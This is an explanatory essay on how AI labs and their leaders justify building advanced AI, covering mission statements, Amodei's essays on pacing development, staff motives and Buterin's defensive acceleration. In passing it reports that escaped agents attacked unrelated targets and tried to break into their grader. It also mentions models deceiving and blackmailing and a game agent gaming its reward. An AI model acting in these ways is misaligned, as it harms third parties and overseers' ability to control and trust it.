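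Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and said it should therefore act as if the scenario might be pessimistic until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Combined with its case for frontier research, this leaves Anthropic in an awkward position, because it expects to learn whether very advanced AI is too dangerous to build by building systems that are nearly that advanced.

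Anthropic also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to have an independent organisation evaluate both capability and safety. Outsiders can check such a threshold far more easily than they can tell which scenario they are in.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. While OpenAI could in principle satisfy its Charter by helping somebody else, Anthropic would abandon part of its stated purpose if it stopped developing AI.

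### The bet in Claude's constitution

By 2026 Anthropic was writing about the benefits of advanced AI much more freely. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) imagine Claude agents compressing decades of science into a few years, defeating ancient diseases and driving growth that lifts billions out of poverty.

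Anthropic calls its decision to develop a technology it considers so dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Clune reasons in much the same way, and both arguments would lose their justification if governments could enforce a worldwide pause, because powerful AI would then not be coming regardless. The labs also help make the premise true, since another well-funded competitor at the frontier makes AI harder to stop. Anthropic hopes that its "race to the top" will make up for this.

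Askell and colleagues also describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. That may well be true, but it makes the mission less useful as a check on the company's decisions, because almost any profitable decision can count as serving it.

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues say they think a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and they accept that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. The strategy is a bet on what to do in a badly coordinated world, so someone can accept it while thinking that the world is developing AI too fast.

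Anthropic alone decides whether it is following its constitution. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay published shortly after the constitution, objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time. A national constitution divides these powers between institutions that can check one another.

### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", as quoted in *Finding humour in AI*, a page on one of its employees. Elsewhere the company says it hopes for breakthroughs that advance science, transform work and improve billions of lives. The mission statement includes building AI as part of the goal and gives no argument for building it. Its only restriction is the word "responsibly", and the company judges for itself what that requires. Google DeepMind also sets out capability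 thresholds in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Framework, so the mission statement is not its only source of limits.

In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a new company with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Fortune, 2024). They named it Safe Superintelligence, after its only planned product. In their founding statement, they call safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of our time, but they name no benefit it would bring and no use for it.

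Safe Superintelligence plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Taken literally, this would require the company to slow down whenever safety fell behind. But safety and capability have no common unit, and the founders do not explain how they would compare them or who would decide. They say their business model protects the work from short-term commercial pressure, since they have no other products to distract them. The same model could make stopping harder, because the company would have nothing to sell if it decided that superintelligence was too dangerous.

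### The proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they credit AI with faster scientific discovery, new businesses, help in finding treatments for disease and stronger national security. They call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. They give keeping people in control as a reason both to build and to set limits.

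*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every word that actually came next a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. With a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. It is an odd scale for comparing AI with people, because language models have predicted the next word better than people for years, including years when they were much worse at reasoning.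 Labs would need other evidence to decide which score makes a model too capable to monitor.

The proposal's aims are stricter than the Charter's. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. The Charter had no equivalent, and if OpenAI stopped competing under the Charter's clause, another lab would carry on.

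But the proposal commits OpenAI to less than the Charter clause, which was a promise OpenAI made on its own, with an example of what would trigger it. The new limits depend on an agreement between labs, and Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

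Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, since a limit with no agreed level forbids nothing. But the alternative also has a problem, because a cautious lab that limits itself falls behind. OpenAI says its September 2026 training pause carried "a real competitive cost". As in Carlsmith's example of the two countries, a lab may be willing to hold back only if its rivals do too. Altman and Brockman would leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a similar proposal they made earlier with Sutskever, which called for the limits on such systems to be set democratically.

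| Document | Benefit | Reason for building | What would stop it | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Broad benefit to humanity, with no examples | Takes AGI for granted; argues for OpenAI's role | A careful rival close to AGI would end OpenAI's competition with it | OpenAI |
| *Core views* (2023) | Few examples | Safety research needs frontier models | Strong evidence that nobody can make advanced AI safe | Anthropic judges the evidence; the world's institutions act on it |
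| Claude's constitution (2026) | Cures, faster science, less poverty | AI is coming regardless | No condition attached to the bet | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's mission | Scientific progress, better lives for billions | Takes it for granted | Nothing beyond "responsibly" | Google DeepMind |
| Safe Superintelligence's statement (2024) | None | Takes it for granted | Safety falling behind capabilities | Not stated |
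| Altman and Brockman's proposal (2026) | Science, medicine, business, security | Benefits and human empowerment | Shared limits, not yet set | Labs by agreement, and society |

### Recruitment, reassurance and accountability

Labs write their mission statements to persuade people, including possible recruits. On its careers pages, Google DeepMind quotes its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on the opportunity to "dramatically improve the lives of billions of people". Safe Superintelligence offers engineers the chance to do their "life's work" on the most important technical challenge of the age. Apparently, Google DeepMind expects applicants to care about helping people, while Safe Superintelligence expects them to care about solving the problem. These companies interview many researchers, so their guesses about what will attract staff are informed, but an engineer might take either job for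 the salary.

The people who wrote these texts may not fully agree with them. Carlsmith is one of the two lead authors of Claude's constitution, which expresses hopes of cures and prosperity, yet he does not think such benefits currently justify the risk. Altman and Brockman signed a joint proposal, but less than two weeks earlier Altman had said that the two of them differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Sutskever had joined them in calling for democratic limits, but his own company's founding statement gave the public no role. If a document is an unreliable guide to the views of the people who wrote it, we can learn very little from it about an evaluator who joined the company three years later.

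Critics also argue that the wording is loose enough to permit anything. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, objects that Anthropic never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom will have strong reasons to accelerate. Anthropic conceded that working on AI might bias its view of how fast the technology was progressing, but this concerns its forecasts and doesn't address what the company would do when safety became expensive.

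According to a criticism described in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing that frontier. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that in 2022 it had used its first Claude model for safety research before deploying it publicly. A reader could reasonably have inferred a policy of staying behind the frontier, but the document contains no promise to do so and therefore cannot show that Anthropic broke one.

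The best answer to these critics is that some promises are specific enough to test. To test a promise, outsiders must be able to tell when its condition has occurred and what the lab must then do. The Charter clause is clear about what OpenAI must do, which is stop competing with its rival and start helping it. It is less clear about when, because OpenAI would estimate the rival's chances itself. Anthropic's planned capability thresholds could meet both requirements. Safe Superintelligence's promise to keep safety ahead meets neither until the company explains how it measures safety. Altman and Brockman's proposal could become easier to test than the Charter if labs agreed on a maximum capability score, a common test to measure it and an independent body to run that test.

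A lab can still avoid failing such a test by changing the promise first, but a specific promise makes the change visible. OpenAI wrote in 2018 exactly what it would do, so journalists could report in 2026 that it no longer promised to step aside. The change is evidence about the company's leadership, and it gives every employee who joined because of the old clause a reason to ask why the company dropped it.

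## What safety researchers and lab leaders say in their own essays

Dario Amodei has written the fullest first-person case for building advanced AI while treating it as dangerous. In four long essays published between October 2024 and November 2026, he describes the benefits he hopes for, the disasters he fears and how fast he thinks companies should go. His view on speed changed over that period, though his hopes hardly did. He gives reasons at each stage, so readers can check whether his values changed or only his beliefs about the world. Other safety and policy staff at the labs have explained their reasons for working there more briefly, and several give quite different ones.

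### The future Amodei hopes for

Amodei closely fits the description of a techno-optimist safety researcher in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), where he writes that he focuses on risks largely because they are all that stands between humanity and "a fundamentally positive future".

He also gives two reasons for having said little about the benefits until then. AI companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists, and he expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do. The second reason fills a gap in Clune's argument. If cures are coming anyway, someone who longs for them should work on safety to address whatever might prevent them.

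Amodei's predictions start from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and would run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The table shows what he thinks could happen in the five to ten years after it arrives.

| Area | What could happen | What could get in the way |
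| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease; cancer cases and deaths down by 95 per cent or more; prevention of Alzheimer's; a lifespan of about 150 years | Slow experiments, poor data, the complexity of living things |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy |
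| Poverty | About half of the health gains reach the poorest countries; in a "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year | Corruption, weak institutions, people refusing treatments |
| Governance | Fairer courts, better public services, democracies stronger than their rivals | AI also improves propaganda and surveillance |

Amodei bases his medical predictions on a claim about how biology advances. He worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, and he estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to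 edit genes. He reasons that if AI multiplied the number of brilliant researchers, it could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

The examples do not establish a tenfold increase. Scientists who make repeated discoveries may have better laboratories as well as more talent, and an idea that looks obvious in hindsight may have needed other findings first. Amodei replies that many successful projects were scrappy and poorly funded, but this is his judgement as a biologist. He also says the details of his list will almost certainly be wrong.

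He is more careful about timing than his critics sometimes suggest. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, and he names five things that extra intelligence cannot simply overcome:

- The physical world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and trials on people can take years.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
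- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow the use of inventions that work.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

AI might loosen some of these limits over time, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. Amodei also expects clinical trials to speed up. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit.

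Amodei's figures for cancer and economic growth are ambitious. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 87 per cent in a century, so a 95 per cent fall would take even longer. Growth of 20 per cent a year for ten years would multiply an economy about sixfold, which would take sub-Saharan Africa from roughly $2,000 a head to $12,000 if its population stayed the same. His figure of 150 years for lifespan is modest beside the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model. Amodei hopes that people who live to 150 might benefit from further advances and live as long as they like, but he says biology may not allow it.

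Amodei is much less hopeful about governance. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy in the way it favours health. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying rivals advanced chips. Even someone who expected no medical benefits from AI could share this reason for haste.

### Why he thought slowing down was impossible

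Fifteen months later, Amodei wrote about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning of civilisation-scale damage. The essay discusses AI systems that pursue their own goals, terrorists who use AI to build weapons, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the side effects of very rapid change.

Amodei nevertheless calls humanity's odds "good". Some pessimists argue that a sufficiently capable AI will almost inevitably seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal. Amodei answers that this wrongly assumes models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In his company's research, models seem to absorb a wide range of human-like personalities from their training text. Some of these could be dangerous, so he considers the risk real, but he doesn't think theory alone shows that it is inevitable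 or even probable. A reader commenting on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei's essay, objected that the pessimists have argued carefully for single-mindedness rather than quietly assuming it. Amodei's reply to the pessimists also doesn't explain why a risk that is not inevitable should leave humanity with good odds.

In the essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees room to slow down only slightly, because export controls on chips could hold back the autocracies for a few years and democracies could use part of that lead to build more carefully.

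But Amodei also wrote that there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, if stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger appeared. He ended by saying that humanity tends to find the strength and wisdom it needs, seemingly at the last minute. *On the Adolescence of Technology* mocks this as the strategy of Inspector Clouseau, the film detective who succeeds by accident. In June 2026, Amodei sounded less sure that institutions would act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

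### The plan to pace AI development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He opened with the benefits of AI, his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and his own survival of an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, Amodei (2026) added that he became a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work.

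This account is more believable because Amodei was doing biology before he had an AI company to promote, so he is unlikely to have invented his interest in cures for the company's benefit. He also has a personal reason to care about delay, since his father might have lived if a cure had come a few years earlier. Yet he tells the story in an essay that argues for going more slowly, so he evidently does not think that the lives lost to delay outweigh everything else.

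Amodei gave two reasons for the call. The first was that recursive self-improvement had started across the industry, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was the incident disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's escaped agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

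His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
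3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to the first step if it is taken alone. In November Amodei partly answered it by proposing legislation that would require every frontier lab to admit evaluators and would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

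Amodei also proposed a speed limit. In a passage Lifland quotes, he suggests that a lab wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Lifland estimates from his modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period would therefore provide only a small part of the time he wants, unless the government lengthened it substantially, which he would allow, or added stricter limits.

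### What changed his mind

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, and he compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models, in his view, provide plenty of evidence about what can go wrong.

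In terms of the break-even example, Amodei believes that a year of waiting would improve safety much more now than it would have in 2023. Bostrom's case for pausing late rather than early rests on the same belief. Amodei reached his new conclusion by changing this estimate, and he did not need to care more about safety or less about cures.

Amodei's January 2026 argument is harder to fit into this story. By then models could work as agents, and he himself listed deception and blackmail among the behaviours researchers had seen, so he could no longer say there was nothing to study. He objected instead that rivals would carry on regardless. The events he cited in September made slowing down more urgent but did not directly make it more feasible, though they may have helped indirectly by alarming other people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk,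 who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to the proposal.

Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he thought it would be useless, and in January 2026 because he thought it would be impossible. A sceptic could argue that when someone keeps a conclusion but changes the argument for it, something else may explain the conclusion, such as a company's interests. But Amodei had also said in January that stronger evidence of imminent danger would justify stronger action. Eight months later he pointed to such evidence and asked for stronger action, as people do when evidence influences them. His January and September positions are also closer than the language suggests, since in both he wanted democracies to give up some of their lead for safety, though more of it in September.

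### Three reasons not to pause

In the second pacing essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely, though he adds of this last point, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The worry about authoritarian states is a strong argument against a pause that only democracies observe, but it does not count against one that China also observes and each side can verify. Amodei has good reason to doubt that governments could arrange such a pause soon. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project take the worry seriously but draw a different conclusion. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard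 to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

This plan is risky too. China might use the talks to catch up, and a government that had paused might struggle to tell when they had failed. But the plan shows that a person can share Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI and still favour a pause, while disagreeing with him about how China would respond.

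The benefits of advanced AI are a strong reason to build it eventually but, as the break-even example shows, a much weaker reason to oppose a delay that makes it safer. Amodei accepts this in principle, since he himself wants to slow down.

The two sides differ most on whether AI can be built safely. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully companies train their models, whether they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He is surely right that the risk isn't fixed, but one of the choices that affects it is how long to wait, so his point supports a pause as much as it supports careful building.

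Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. If alignment takes many years, America's lead over China is far too short, and an international agreement becomes necessary. If Amodei is right that a year or two would achieve a great deal, the lead might be enough. Most of their disagreement about policy comes from the question of how long alignment will take, and neither of them can demonstrate the answer.

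The promise to stop is weaker than it appears. Someone who gave safe development a one-in-ten chance would still believe it was possible, so the promise, read literally, would let Anthropic continue at very bad odds. Amodei probably means something stricter, since he claims the risks can be very small. But he names no test result or level of risk that would lead Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's description of a pessimistic scenario in *Core views* was somewhat more specific.

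Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei always opens by asserting, without argument, that AI has great potential and that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is unfair about the benefits, which Amodei argued for at length in 2024, but much fairer about safety. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what happens "if everything goes right", and Amodei's later essays list sensible precautions without showing that they would be enough for a system far more capable than people. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards mostly work on today's models, apart from their economic and social effects, so the dispute is about whether careful engineering will still work on much stronger ones.

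### How the race to the top is meant to work

Amodei wants somebody to build AI carefully because he hopes for cures and fears autocracies. Those motives do not explain why the world needed one more company doing it. His argument for another company is the "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. He stresses that this is different from rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

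Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy any safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

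The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection of his company's influence. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which could mislead rivals about what recruits care about. His more serious objection is that a lab that stays at the frontier pushes its rivals to move faster as well as more carefully. If the leading labs' safety standards are still far too low for superintelligence, AI development speeds up without becoming safe enough.

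Amodei concedes much of this. He says that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz rightly focuses on that point, because if Anthropic could keep much of its influence from second place, it has less reason to stay in first. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and in November it delayed training its next model. Nobody has measured how much of its influence Anthropic would lose by falling further back.

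### Researchers and policy staff with other reasons

Other people at the labs also want AI to go well but may not share Amodei's reasons for building it. Some hope for its benefits, some want to limit the harm from a technology they expect to arrive anyway, and some are fascinated by it. Many have more than one of these motives.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, holds the views closest to Amodei's. He began his 2025 essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* by observing that technology has, on the whole, made people's lives longer, healthier and better. He wrote that he believed AI could do the same, and that researchers could solve the technical problem of getting it to follow instructions. These beliefs are techno-optimist, though they do not by themselves explain why he joined a lab. In another essay that year, he warned that AI safety would not solve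 itself.

Carlsmith is the clearest contrast, since he works at a lab that builds advanced AI but does so mainly to reduce harm. He came to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he had written reports on AI systems that might seek power or pretend to share their developers' aims. He took the job because he thought helping to design Claude's character could reduce the danger. If governments enforced a sound worldwide halt to frontier development, he would lose much of the reason for his job but get the kind of policy he supports. Someone who joined mainly to bring about cures would be disappointed by the halt.

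Jan Leike's explanation also focuses on the danger. He co-led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team until he resigned in May 2024. In his public posts about leaving, he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. He called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous, and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same work. He didn't mention cures, but he was explaining a resignation, so this is only weak evidence that he doesn't care about them. Still, he chose his employer based on where he thought he could do alignment research properly, which is not a techno-optimist reason.

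Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. Before joining, he argued in a 2022 forum post that people need no special concern for the distant future to work on AI risk, because even a 1 per cent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within their lifetimes is reason enough. This is a reason to work on safety, but it doesn't explain why he chose Google DeepMind. Like Amodei in the story about his father, Nanda appeals to concern for people alive today, though he focuses on those AI might kill rather than those it might save.

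Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, does research similar to Nanda's. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he discussed both beauty and safety as reasons to study neural networks. A researcher drawn to that beauty might want access to frontier models because they are the most interesting ones to examine, even if they had no practical benefits. Scientific interest is easy to overlook, but it can keep someone at a lab even if their hopes or fears change.

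Jack Clark, another co-founder, is known for his policy work and is harder to classify as a techno-optimist. In a talk reprinted in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), he calls himself "a true technology optimist", meaning that he expects people to be able to build AGI, perhaps soon. Someone could share that expectation and still be certain that AGI would kill everyone. Clark also says he is optimistic about aligning AI but "deeply afraid".

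Jack Clark traces his interest to his years as a technology journalist, when he became convinced that the large data centres companies were building would matter to civilisation, though he didn't know how. He joined OpenAI soon after its founding and watched models improve as the company gave them more computing power. To explain his fear, he recalls a 2016 AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Instead of finishing, the boat went round in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that earned more points. Clark thinks that training today's models to be helpful involves the same problem. He wants the public to force labs to publish what they know about the dangers, and he says the rest of the world deserves a vote.

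In his talk "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", Jack Clark does not argue for AI by promising cures or abundance. The reasons he gives are mostly curiosity and a sense of responsibility. This may partly reflect the occasion, and he might have said more about medicine to an audience of doctors. According to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he expects AI to bring economic growth of 3 to 5 per cent, not the 20 to 30 per cent that techno-optimists predict.

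### How far to trust these accounts

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith writes that technology like Anthropic's might destroy humanity's future. This is awkward to say about the company he was joining, so it is better evidence of what he thinks. He showed a draft to Anthropic's communications staff, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the published version still includes the warning. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A reader replied that someone who evaluates Claude should avoid holding shares that could lose value if he finds it unsafe. Carlsmith's candour makes his essay more credible, but following the reader's advice would do more to protect his judgement.

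Amodei's hopes for medicine are less awkward, because they also help to sell AI. Commentators suggest that his warnings may serve his interests too, though they seem to go against them. Quartz describes *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a positioning statement by the head of a frontier lab. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may lose little from a slowdown that applies to everyone and keeps it in front. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't think the public should rely on it. He notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the concern was not strong enough to make Amodei delay the sale.

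Essays are an especially poor guide to which of an author's reasons matters most. Amodei wants AI to produce cures and also wants democracies to have it before autocracies do, and at present both reasons favour building it. If China and the United States agreed to a pause that each could verify, the fear of autocracies getting ahead would no longer be a reason against pausing. His response would show much more clearly how much he is driven by hope for the benefits, and how much delay he would accept to obtain them safely.

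## Defensive acceleration as a programme between speed and restraint

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, introduced defensive acceleration (d/acc), the idea of speeding up protective technologies first. He is a programmer and donor, not a safety researcher, but like Amodei he hopes technology will end disease and fears that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Amodei's essays mostly concern how fast companies should improve AI, while Buterin starts by asking which technologies should come first.

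### Andreessen's manifesto and e/acc

Buterin was answering *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He reasons that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely, since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He thinks free markets steer technology well, and he calls the combination of the two the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land. He favours accelerationism, which means deliberately driving technological development forward, because he thinks each advance tends to speed up the next.

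Andreessen describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else. He concludes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he calls letting people die for lack of such technology "a form of murder". Unlike Bostrom, he counts the people who would die while waiting but not those a hasty launch could kill.

Effective accelerationism had been spreading online since 2022 with a similar message. Its best-known promoter, Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos and runs the computing company Extropic.

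### Buterin's argument

Fortune (2023) presented *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a 10,000-word essay, as a response to Andreessen. Buterin begins with similar views. Over the past century, life expectancy rose so much that the two world wars and the Spanish flu look like brief dips on a chart. He thinks delaying technology in general by even a decade is enormously harmful, and says he is very uneasy about arguments for slowing it down. He also sympathises with e/acc's impatience, because he thinks the American drug regulator delays too many treatments.

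Vitalik Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about who should steer technology. In his view, people often fix the problems that technology causes, but they have to decide to do it, and the pursuit of profit will not lead them in the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after people spent decades worrying about the climate and paying for research.

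AI is his main exception to the rule that technology turns out well. He regards it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours, so the printing press is a poor comparison. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors, but a hostile superintelligence might not. He relies on instrumental convergence, the argument that AI will seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. Amodei disputes this argument. Even a friendly superintelligence worries him, because humans might end up as its pets.

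He also fears that a regime with robot armies and automated surveillance might last forever. Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to watch the population, and some of these people refuse. Robot armies would obey, and automated surveillance would leave opponents nowhere to regroup.

Buterin therefore wants people to start by building things that make attacks harder, whether they come from a virus, a government or an AI. This follows fairly naturally from his premises, but they also support slowing the dangerous technology, and in 2023 he said little about how to do that.

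### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into four areas. The two digital ones differ in how easily people agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's account is a thief, but people argue about what counts as misinformation.

| Kind of defence | Threat | One of Buterin's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Starlink's satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected |
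| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters and far-ultraviolet light against airborne germs |
| Cyber | Hacking and spying | Zero-knowledge proofs, with which someone can prove they are a citizen without revealing which one |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Community Notes on Twitter, now X, which shows corrections approved by users across the political spectrum |

In *d/acc*, a follow-up published in January, Buterin (2025) imagines how the biological defences would work together in 2042. Waste water monitoring has already caught two outbreaks. When a new virus appears, pocket air testers get a software update to detect it, and laboratories can make a vaccine within weeks from open instructions. Most people rely on filtered air. About 60 per cent of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out.

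Several measures can together stop an epidemic even if none is very effective alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halved that, and masks and staying at home cut the remainder by 40 per cent, each case would lead to 0.9 new ones, and the disease would fade away without anyone having to order a lockdown. Buterin values avoiding such orders as much as the lives saved, because he thinks societies that can defend themselves easily need less coercion. His historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with an unusually weak central government.

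In the follow-up he adds that tools that help people survive often help them thrive too. Cheap medical scanners could help treat cancer, and solar panels with batteries provide both clean growth and power when the grid fails. This makes d/acc attractive to a techno-optimist, because much of the work both brings benefits sooner and reduces danger. Frontier AI is the hard case because the benefits and the danger come from the same system.

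### What decentralisation adds

Bostrom proposed the core idea of d/acc in a 2002 paper on existential risks, calling it differential technological development. He wanted people to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, that meant favouring vaccines and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Buterin tells effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, that d/acc is a rebranding of their idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

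That emphasis changes which defences are acceptable. Buterin gives an example of defence without decentralisation, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to check. The example comes from another of Bostrom's papers, on what it might take to survive if new inventions made mass destruction easy. Buterin objects that the people at the centre are often the source of the danger. He points out that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

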